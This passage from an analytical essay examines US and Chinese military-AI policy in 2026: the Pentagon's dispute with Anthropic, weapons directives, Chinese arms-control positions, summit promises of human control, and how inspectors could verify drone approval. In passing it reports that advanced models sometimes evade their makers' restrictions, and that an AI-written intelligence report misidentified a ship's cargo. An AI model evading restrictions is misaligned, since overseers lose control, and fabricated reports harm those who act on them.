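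The party that refused emphasized the rival more than the party that wanted speed. Amodei (2026) wrote of using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries" in the opening line of *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Fear of the rival's victory led him to want American forces to have powerful AI, but it also gave him a reason for limits. If an autocratic victory is terrible partly because autocrats surveil their citizens, then a democracy that uses AI to surveil its own has brought some of that harm on itself. Like a state in the earlier game that takes accidents into account, he could fear the rival and still refuse to rush, because he thought the weapon would be unreliable. Parnell's argument concerned American operations and soldiers, so it would have been the same against any enemy.

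The department had a reasonable argument too. Few people would want a supplier to decide in the middle of a war which operations its product may support, and a company, unlike an elected government, does not answer to voters. But American law does not forbid autonomous weapons, so without Anthropic's limits the main restriction on "any lawful use" is Directive 3000.09, which the department writes for itself. Parnell's assurance about weapons without human involvement required no concession and was easier to abandon quietly than a contract term, so Beijing could learn little from it.

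Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a national-security risk. The restrictions cover the military's own use of Claude and its contractors' use on Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

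The department meanwhile found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June memorandum. It can now switch to another company if it objects to a supplier's limits.

### The June memorandum

The June 2026 memorandum in which Trump made the charge about competitors also turned parts of the Anthropic dispute into general policy. The White House ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

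Trump also told agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In the same document, he required every AI system they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and told them to test, evaluate and verify each one. He ordered them to draft standard testing methods within 120 days and to plan a range for testing AI, and he directed research on making AI more controllable.

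These demands are real, but they require less than they appear to. Trump defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A commander who learned that a drone had hit the wrong vehicles, and then grounded the rest, would seem to meet this definition. It does not require that a person approve a strike in advance or be able to stop one already under way. A Chinese planner would still have to consult Directive 3000.09 to learn whether American weapons need human approval to strike.

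Trump ordered Hegseth to update that directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. Gallego feared that an update would shorten testing and reduce human judgment, and asked how the department would prevent friendly fire. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work. A commander whose drones attack his own vehicles does have good reason to demand more testing, but this is less reassuring about errors that hurt only foreign civilians. Horowitz also urged Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law.

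The Senate has begun to do this. One of its committees has approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The June version of the Senate's defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. It left "appropriate" undefined, much as the directive does.

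No updated directive seems to have appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 version as current when they wrote about weapons reviews on 23 September. The department may have finished a text without publishing it, but the law would then require it to inform the defence committees. For anyone worried about recklessness, the delay at least keeps the old safeguards in place while officials work on new ones.

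### A more cautious course?

Klare, writing in September for the Arms Control Association's magazine, saw the June memorandum and an executive order of 2 June as part of a turn towards caution. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which new AI models are advanced enough to need attention, and developers may submit those models for government review before release. Klare attributed the change to evidence that advanced models sometimes evade their makers' restrictions, to the quarrel with Anthropic, and to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

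His best evidence is the passage on testing. In January Hegseth mentioned testing in a sentence about blockers, and five months later Trump required it. Agencies must also align their existing policies with the June memorandum, so on paper the later, more careful text prevails.

The rest of Klare's evidence is weaker. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which the law already forbade. The clause on ending contracts restrains companies more than it restrains the military, and Klare himself describes it as a way to prevent corporate overreach. It could reduce caution, since a supplier that knows what happened to Anthropic may hesitate to warn that its model is unreliable. The executive order covers commercial models and hacking, and has little bearing on autonomous weapons.

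If American policy has turned towards caution, fear of America's own systems caused it more than any change of opinion about China. None of the causes Klare lists involves a rival showing restraint. Trump's harshest remark about competitors' oversight appears in the same document as his demand for controllable weapons, which suggests that an official can distrust a rival's ethics and still want to keep safeguards.

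Hegseth's largest step since then came on 30 September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes under a single four-star commander. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting, and that he drew his main lesson, the need for a system built to adapt quickly, from the war in Ukraine. He was concerned with how fast cheap drones change, a problem that would exist even if every army obeyed the same rules.

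*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials setting up the command circulated its timetable on 30 November. They want to nominate its first commander by 7 January, and the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They said that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers. They gave the command the task of building drones quickly and cheaply enough to win "the cost exchange", meaning that each drone should cost the enemy more than it costs the United States.

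## Chinese statements about American restraint, and Chinese policy

On 11 March 2026, almost three months before Trump accused America's competitors of neglecting human oversight, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, accused the United States of much the same thing. A reporter had asked him about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about its use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang condemned "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and warned that the catastrophe in *The Terminator*, an American film in which machines make war on people, could become real.

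### What Chinese officials hold against the United States

Neither Jiang nor Trump gave an example. Jiang's milder complaint, that AI has too much influence on decisions in war, had some basis. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reports that American forces used AI more extensively in Iran than in any earlier war, and that Palantir's Maven Smart System analysed data from many sources and recommended operations. But a commander can reject a recommendation, so this falls short of algorithms deciding who dies.

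China's Ministry of National Defense published Jiang's answer in Chinese and English under the title *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, roughly "Military uses of AI should be led by people and kept from running out of control". The English version is firmer, since it says that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", while the Chinese says only that people should lead. The difference probably matters little, because an earlier spokesman, Wu Qian, had promised in Chinese that weapons would always stay under human control, as Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* records. Still, an American analyst who read only the English would have thought that Jiang had made a firmer commitment to his Chinese audience than he had.

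He did not name Anthropic, although the question was plainly about its dispute with the Pentagon. Chinese commentators spoke more openly. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that models such as Claude are too unpredictable for autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon's push could fuel a global arms race. A commentator in the state newspaper China Daily asked who would stand trial if a machine attacked a school bus it had mistaken for a missile launcher, and quoted Anthropic's chief executive on the unreliability of such systems. These critics could use an American company's argument against the American government because Anthropic had refused the government in public and then sued it. A Chinese company with the same worry would be much less likely to voice it publicly.

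One exchange that month came close to a spiral. A Chinese television reporter asked the foreign ministry about Pentagon plans to use AI to look for weaknesses in China's power grids and other networks. The reporter quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's stance, who justified the plans as a response to China and "the lack of guardrails". The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that China would protect itself "with all measures necessary" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*).

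Someone close to the Pentagon gave China's lack of safeguards as the reason for an American programme, which Trump and Hegseth had not done in their memoranda. Mao then gave that programme as a reason for Chinese countermeasures. The evidence is thin, since it rests on one anonymous remark repeated in a question. Mao also said that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure since before the development of AI, and if she was right, the missing safeguards explain little of the dispute.

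### The three fears in Chinese form

Most of the official Chinese complaints express fear of an American victory. In the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office (2025) wrote that "a certain country", plainly the United States, was seeking absolute strategic superiority. Jiang opposed using a lead in AI to pursue military dominance or to undermine other countries' sovereignty. Trump had complained about how competitors use AI, whereas these officials worried mainly about what the United States would do to others once it had better weapons, and thorough testing of those weapons would not reassure them about that.

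China also fears being outpaced, but this fear has little to do with ethics. Ambassador Shen Jian told a United Nations meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The State Council Information Office wrote that China was modernising in line with "global military revolution trends". Even a perfectly ethical United States would put China under the same pressure if it fielded AI quickly.

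As for cheating, the same office complained that the United States had weakened arms control by withdrawing from agreements. Withdrawing openly is not cheating, but a Chinese official deciding whether an American promise on AI would last ten years might not care much about the difference. Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors applies here.

None of these officials argued that American carelessness obliges China to test its own weapons less. They would be unlikely to say so in public, because it would discredit their accusation. The State Council Information Office declared that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It then described the military modernisation that China was pursuing instead, and added that China must prepare for the worst case. A government that modernises to keep up with trends set largely by its rival may be in a race even if it denies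 it.

### What China has promised about its own weapons

The main Chinese commitments date from December 2021. In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) wrote that weapons using AI must be under human control and that countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also asked countries to avoid "the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences", which is close to a rule against reckless deployment.

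Later papers mostly repeat these points. The foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has one sentence on military AI, which calls on all countries, especially major ones, to take a prudent and responsible attitude. The ministry's submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), also proposed testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk.

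Taken literally, the Chinese promise is stricter than the American directive in one respect. Directive 3000.09 allows a drone that loses radio contact with its operators to carry on within the limits its commander set. The Chinese wording requires that a person be able to suspend the drone at any time, which is impossible without a radio link.

China promises human control over "relevant" weapon systems but has not said which systems are relevant, so it is unclear how strict the promise is in practice. The American directive similarly leaves "appropriate" human judgment undefined. However, the United States has published its approval procedure and its exemptions, while the Chinese papers name no approving officials or required tests. The State Council Information Office wrote in 2025 of the "necessity to establish a quality control system", which suggests that the system was not yet complete.

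Recklessness here means falling short of a state's own standards, which is hard to judge on the Chinese side because only the Chinese military knows what testing it considers sufficient. An outsider can say that the Pentagon waived a review that its directive required, but could ask only whether the use of a Chinese weapon was "premature".

### Which weapons China would ban

American doubts about Chinese sincerity centre on meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty through which states have restricted weapons such as blinding lasers. In December 2016 China supported a binding agreement on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the treaty's laser protocol. In April 2018 it submitted a position paper that left out this support and defined the weapons very narrowly.

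A few days later, on 13 April, China's delegation nevertheless said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), an international coalition that wants a treaty, listed China among 26 states in favour of a ban. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the proposal covered only use, so China could have gone on developing and storing the weapons. Also on 13 April, China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The contest was technically consistent with the proposal, which Kania criticised for allowing such development.

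A ban on use alone has some merit because an attack, unlike a change in software, leaves wreckage and witnesses, though these might not show whether a person had approved it. The wider ban on developing and stockpiling biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme.

The definition is harder to defend. China (2022) restated it in a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, which describes the ones to prohibit by five characteristics:

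- The weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed a ban on weapons with all five characteristics. It described the list as open to additions, but a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, so a longer list would ban fewer weapons. In the same paper, China defined a second class, "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control, let people suspend them at any time, and comply with the laws of war. The table applies both tests to some imaginary weapons.

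| Weapon | Would China ban it? | Would it be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that kills anyone it meets, ignores recall and teaches itself new tactics | Yes | No |
| The same drone without the ability to learn | No | No |
| A drone that ignores recall but attacks only tanks | No | No |
| A drone that picks its own targets while an operator can call it off | No | Probably |
| An unarmed reconnaissance drone that flies itself | No | Neither test applies |

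As the second row shows, the ban would not cover a machine that kills indiscriminately and does not respond to orders if that machine could not learn. Such a machine is already illegal, since the laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the ban would add very little to existing law. Countries that accepted it would also give up little military advantage, because a general has no use for a weapon that he cannot control and that might attack his own troops.

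Kania found a further weakness by comparing the diplomats' definition with the army's. The Chinese military's official 2011 dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that distinguishes targets doesn't kill regardless of target, so weapons that met the army's definition fell outside the class that the diplomats offered to ban. The dictionary was seven years old by then, and Kania acknowledges that military thinking had moved on.

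She suspected a deliberate strategy. Chinese officers write of "legal warfare", the use of law to restrict and discredit an adversary, and she thought Beijing might want to put pressure on democracies, whose citizens care more about killer robots, while keeping its own options open. In the earlier game, an aggressive government also calls itself a dove, because it loses nothing by doing so. As a precedent, she noted that China had denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while building up its own forces for attacking computer networks. But she also cited research by Iain Johnston showing that China after Mao did sometimes accept arms control treaties that constrained it.

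### The Chinese reply

*China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed members of the Chinese delegation and found that they did not regard China's definition as narrow. The delegates thought that fast technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human involvement at all. That answers part of the objection, since such weapons are much easier to build now than in 2018. It doesn't explain why a weapon should also have to kill indiscriminately and teach itself new abilities before it is banned.

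The class of acceptable weapons is a better defence. Without it, anything outside the ban would have been permitted by default, but China's 2022 proposal called for human control of those weapons too. However, the proposal let each country choose its own measures according to its own situation. It also warned that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences, and opponents of a ban in Washington make a similar argument. The two drones in the table that China would neither ban nor accept would be left to the judgment of whichever government owned them.

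In 2025 China's State Council Information Office objected to "discriminatory and exclusive" standards and codes of conduct that "certain country blocs" had drawn up for space, cyberspace and AI. It said these could not replace norms that everyone accepts. Applied to autonomous weapons, the complaint would be that Americans first decide what they want to build and then define responsible use to include it. The directive partly supports this, since American officials decide what its terms mean and which weapons are exempt from senior review. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain rejected proposals for a ban, so a Chinese diplomat could say that a narrow ban was more than Washington had offered.

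Both charges are largely correct. Each government drew its line where it would not hinder its own forces. A cautious state would do this as well as a cynical one, so the drafting cannot show which kind either of them is. Either government could give better evidence of its motives by accepting a ban on weapons that a military would want, such as drones that hunt people without an operator.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

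Chinese fears of unreliable American software gained a concrete example in September 2026. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, described the incident based on a CNN report. In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst then used AI to write a report, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme and circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review exposed the mistake.

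CNN relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war", and could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, summarised the same report for the American website Engadget. Campbell describes a near attack, while Feng describes a boarding. Either would have been an act of force against a Chinese vessel based on a fabrication.

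Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan, told the Global Times that risks arise when speed takes precedence over verification. American critics of Hegseth's January strategy have made much the same argument. The episode counts both for and against the Pentagon, because the software's error reached an operation but human review then stopped it.

The chatbot was not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 did not cover it. China's proposals would not have covered it either. In its 2022 paper, China held that autonomy outside the chain of steps leading to a strike raises no humanitarian concern, and gave drones that collect intelligence as its example. But in the case of the Chinese ship, bad intelligence nearly led to force.

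Unlike the three fears, this worry is more about a careless rival than an unscrupulous one. It gives China no reason to hurry, since fielding its own untested chatbots would not make American ones more accurate. But suspicion would have made such an accident more dangerous. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection of essays by Chinese scholars, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. If the troops had boarded, Beijing would have had to decide whether the Americans had believed the report or used it as a pretext. Officials who already thought that Washington used AI to violate other countries' sovereignty would probably have concluded that it was a pretext.

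### Human control and the party's control

The People's Liberation Army is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party and exists partly to keep the party in power, so China's leaders have a reason for caution about military AI that doesn't depend on American opinion or concern for foreign civilians. Kania described a command culture of centralised control, in which superiors hesitate to give initiative to subordinates, let alone machines. She therefore thought the army was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons. She also cited a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

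Kania also expected restraint because AI in 2018 was too immature and brittle to be worth the risk. That reason has weakened as the technology has improved, but the party still wants to stay in command. The State Council Information Office said in 2025 that weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". It described nuclear command as highly centralised, with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party runs the military. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China treats AI risks as a matter of party security as well as international security.

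An American who thinks Chinese leaders have no scruples could still believe this part of their promise, because keeping it is in their own interest. Marshal Akhromeev did not need to trust the Americans either when he reportedly refused an automatic nuclear trigger. Such self-interest is better evidence than a white paper because it does not depend on anyone's good faith.

The party's desire for weapons that obey it is only partly reassuring, because the American accusation is partly about what it would order them to do. A drone that attacks a crowded port on command is under full human control. Kania also found that Chinese officers seemed less averse than others to having a person supervise a weapon without approving each strike. Directive 3000.09 allows the same arrangement, so the two militaries may be closer on this question than their spokesmen suggest.

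Distrust of subordinates could eventually also have the opposite effect, because a leadership that keeps purging its generals may come to prefer machines that carry out orders exactly. This is speculation for now, and Kania expected the unpredictability of advanced AI to remain an obstacle even if the army one day trusted software more than people.

### Plans and contests

On 13 March 2026, two days after Jiang's warning about *The Terminator*, the Chinese government released the outline of its five-year plan for 2026–2030. *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (Tang 2026) finds that the plan's defence chapters are the first issued under Xi Jinping to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare. The chapters also call for better "green channels", or fast lanes, to bring advanced civilian technology into the armed forces. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan emphasises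 AI and unmanned and autonomous systems.

The green channels resemble Hegseth's 30-day rule for commercial models. Mao Ning had complained earlier that month that Washington asks its technology companies to serve American military targets, and the green channels have roughly the same purpose in China. None of the new elements Tang describes concerns testing or human control, although one would not expect weapons rules in a national economic plan.

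The plan's timing does not show that it was a reaction to American policy. Much of its defence language repeats earlier plans, and Xi set up a commission to draw civilian industry into military work in 2017, nine years before Hegseth's AI strategy. Tang takes the repetition as a sign that past reforms fell short. Civilian firms remain largely shut out of the defence industry, and some regions were slow to apply the policy or stalled. New regulations and a purge of the department that handles equipment are meant to fix these problems.

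Tang's account bears on the American fear of being outpaced by a China without scruples. In this account, the Chinese military struggles to get civilian technology at all, and its leaders are pressing for speed because procurement is slow. Skipped safety tests play no part in it. Hegseth describes his own department in much the same way. Tang does not conclude that the threat is small, because the Chinese military made substantial progress over the past decade despite these problems and could make another leap if it solved them. A faster procurement channel could also become a way around testing, but the plan's new language does not establish that it will.

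The Chinese military's promises are harder to compare with what it has fielded than with what it plans. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania found it pursuing drone swarms, AI for electronic warfare and software to help commanders make decisions. The 2018 swarm contest, and the naval test of more than 50 drones that Meserole cites, show what the services wanted to learn, but not how many swarms units now have or whether an operator must approve each attack. Outsiders can see almost nothing of the software that advises commanders, and the Chinese definition does not cover it because it carries no payload and leaves the decision to a person.

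China has promised control, and a swarm may or may not be under control, so neither a contest nor a plan can show that China has broken its word. Jiang's case against the Americans has the same limits. Reports that Maven recommended operations in Iran show that the software was in use, but not how carefully officers checked its advice.

### What outsiders can read

American judgments of Chinese military ethics often rest on a small part of what Chinese writers publish. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, ran a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on war in an age of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (2026) reports that Western policy outlets gave the article no sustained attention beyond a brief note in a newsletter. A specialist blog published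 a partial translation a year later, but it contained errors. The translator warns that Americans risk needless escalation if they overestimate Chinese ambitions and may be caught off guard if they underestimate Chinese strategic thinking.

More translation would help, but readers can mistake a translated article for official policy. Soviet officers may have read an article in an American army journal as a statement of American plans. An article in the Chinese military's own newspaper is probably closer to official thinking than that one was, but two writers imagining future wars do not set the rules for today's drones.

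China's State Council Information Office argued in a discussion of nuclear weapons that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice, and that each country should decide voluntarily what to disclose. A state with a smaller arsenal has good reason to hide where its missiles are. But intentions are the hardest thing for a rival to verify, and American planners who distrust China are unlikely to accept its account of its intentions.

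The two suspicions rest on different evidence. A Chinese planner can read both Hegseth's order to hurry and the directive that still requires testing. An American planner has general promises and a definition that exempts nearly everything useful, but no published Chinese order to hurry or to test. China's military may be careful and keep its rules secret, or it may have few rules. If China published its procedure for approving autonomous weapons, foreigners could at least compare its later conduct with that procedure.

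## Agreements on human control of military AI, 2023–2026

The United States and China have made several promises together since 2023, most of them about human control of AI, but neither has published enough about its weapons for the other to check its promises. They often describe the same promise in different words, and sometimes only one of them reports it.

### From a declaration to a nuclear promise

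In February 2023 the United States published a nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other governments to endorse it. Endorsing governments agreed, among other things, to test military AI rigorously throughout its working life and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia did not endorse it.

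Beijing probably objected more to Washington's role in the drafting than to the content. In 2021 China's foreign ministry had itself asked governments to make sure that people could suspend AI weapons at any time. Chinese officials dislike codes of conduct that Washington drafts with its partners, as the State Council Information Office made clear in 2025.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made more progress on their own. 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a Chinese state television report on whether the two countries had reached a turning point on AI, describes the steps they took. After the presidents met in San Francisco in 2023, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI, which began in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the American wording that Lonergan quotes. The Chinese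 wording matches it. Both governments also recorded a promise to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, so a government can build AI into other parts of its nuclear systems without breaking it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov's computer had no part in deciding whether to launch, but it sent his superiors a warning that American missiles were on the way. Even Perimeter would arguably have complied, because a crew stood between the sensors and the launch order, though the crew could do little more than hesitate. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the researcher Lora Saalman called the promise an important point of agreement but noted that both countries seemed to be building AI more deeply into their nuclear and related systems.

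The promise is also easy to keep, because hardly any leader wants software to start a nuclear war. A rival therefore learns little from the promise.

The talks then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, given how fast the technology was moving. President Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should resume talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

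### Washington, September 2026

Shortly before Xi's return visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the statements the two governments issued after the summit. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", and the Chinese government said "in November". The White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence, wherever the Chinese wrote "AI".

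The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new term for artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The matter was trivial, but it shows that the White House may announce more agreement with Xi than Beijing confirms.

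Xi said at the White House that people must keep control of AI, and that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, Trump favoured dialogue and cooperation on AI but did not repeat Xi's point about control. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

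It is unclear how far the incident channel exists in practice. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood the channel was already running. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

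### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI, and he gave two versions of the agreement. One was that people should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both.

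The Chinese account does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), roughly "Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, a statement that does not mention military operations. Xinhua attributes the statement to Xi alone, and reports Trump mentioning "super intelligence" only as a field for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

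| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | SI dialogue and a channel for SI incidents | AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents; Xi calls for human control of AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to Bessent | Xi calls for AI to remain under human control; no mention of military operations |

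Bessent may still have been right. Chinese summaries of such meetings are short and leave much out, and the promise fits what Chinese spokesmen had said all year. But he runs the Treasury, which has no authority over weapons, and he was speaking on television about a conversation between Trump and Xi. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

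It matters a great deal which of Bessent's versions is the real one, as a few imaginary cases show.

| Case | A human in "any military decision" | A human launches each "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|
| Software begins a large air campaign by itself | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| A general orders an invasion, and drones then choose whom to attack | Breaks it, unless ordering the invasion counts as involvement | Keeps it |
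| A lone drone picks out and sinks a patrol boat | Breaks it, unless launching the drone counts as involvement | Keeps it, unless sinking one boat is a major operation |
| Officers order a boarding because a chatbot misreported a ship's cargo | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The second version forbids almost nothing that either military would want to do. The first could forbid a lot, but only if somebody defined "involved". Under Directive 3000.09, for instance, the Pentagon could argue that a commander who sends out a drone to choose its own targets within set limits has exercised human judgment. Neither version would have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, since people were involved throughout.

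### Why a promise of human control proves little

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct consequences for the sender and doesn't bind them. Such a message can still carry information, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model it can even prevent a race. But a government that plans to rush has as much reason to promise human control as one that plans to hold back. For example, the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons after deciding to break it.

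A general promise of human control should do little to change a rival's mind, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an American planner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China's government is reckless and will rush. Suppose also that a careful government would certainly make the promise, and that nine in ten reckless ones would too. Of 100 possible governments, 40 careful ones and 54 reckless ones would make the promise, so a planner who hears it should lower the chance of a rush to 54 in 94, or about 57 percent. In the first version of the earlier game, rushing was the better choice when that chance was above 50 percent, so it remains the planner's better choice after the promise.

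A signal that is hard for a reckless government to send would give the planner more information. If only one in ten reckless governments would take a step that every careful government would take, a planner who sees the rival take it should lower his estimate that the rival is reckless to 6 in 46, or 13 percent. That is far below one half but slightly above the one-in-eight limit that applied when he dreaded the rival's victory.

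Asking for costly signals can increase suspicion, because fear may lead careful governments to refuse too. If half of careful governments refuse, a planner who puts the chance of a rush at 60 percent should lower that estimate to 23 percent when the other government takes the step and raise it to 73 percent when it refuses. If Beijing rejected a demand for inspections, Washington could therefore become more suspicious than before it asked, even if Beijing refused because it feared espionage.

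Officials' public statements since Lima give little sign that the promises reassured anyone. Sixteen months after Lima, Jiang Bin accused the United States of letting algorithms decide who lives, and in June 2026 Trump accused America's competitors of neglecting human oversight. The Lima promise may have failed, or it may have been too narrow to address complaints about conventional weapons. Public accusations are also weak evidence of what officials believe.

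The mood was little warmer around the two 2026 summits. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying, in the context of relations with China, that "whoever wins AI wins". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders disagreed on regulation. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He may be right that a government can compete for chips and still want humans to decide whether to start a war. But Chinese officials judging American intentions would have noticed the chip restrictions as well as the military understanding.

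Such promises may have some use besides changing the rival's mind. An American officer can cite the president's promise to defend an approval step that a colleague wants to remove, and a Chinese officer can cite Xi's. Both would have a stronger case if the two governments had published the same sentence about weapons after Shenzhen.

### How an inspector could check a drone

A drone that waits for a person's approval may differ only in its software from one that doesn't, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking.

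A test flight can show that a drone is able to attack without human approval, but it can't rule that out. Suppose two governments agree that a certain type of attack drone must wait for a person to approve each strike, and one of them lets a foreign inspector examine the drones at a base. The inspector could start by watching one fly on a test range while engineers jam its radio link. If it attacks a dummy target, it has broken the rule. If it doesn't, she has learned only how it behaved that day, because an officer may be able to select a different mode before take-off.

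She would therefore need to look inside. Each further check would close one way of cheating and leave another.

| What the inspector does | What she learns | What could still deceive her |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the program's source code | This program waits for approval | The drone may run a different program |
| Copies the drone's memory with her own equipment and compares it with the code | The drone runs the program she read | Another chip may also be able to release the weapon |
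| Traces the circuits that release the weapon | Nothing fires without an approval message | A computer on the ground may send the message automatically |
| Watches the operators at work | A person sends the message | The operators may behave differently when she has left |

In the second step she must use her own equipment, because engineers could have altered the drone to report whatever memory contents she expected. The last two steps would take her from the drone to the control station, where approval can become a formality. An operator who approves a strike every two seconds sends real messages, but few people would call that human judgment. She would need records of how long operators took, what they could see and how often they refused.

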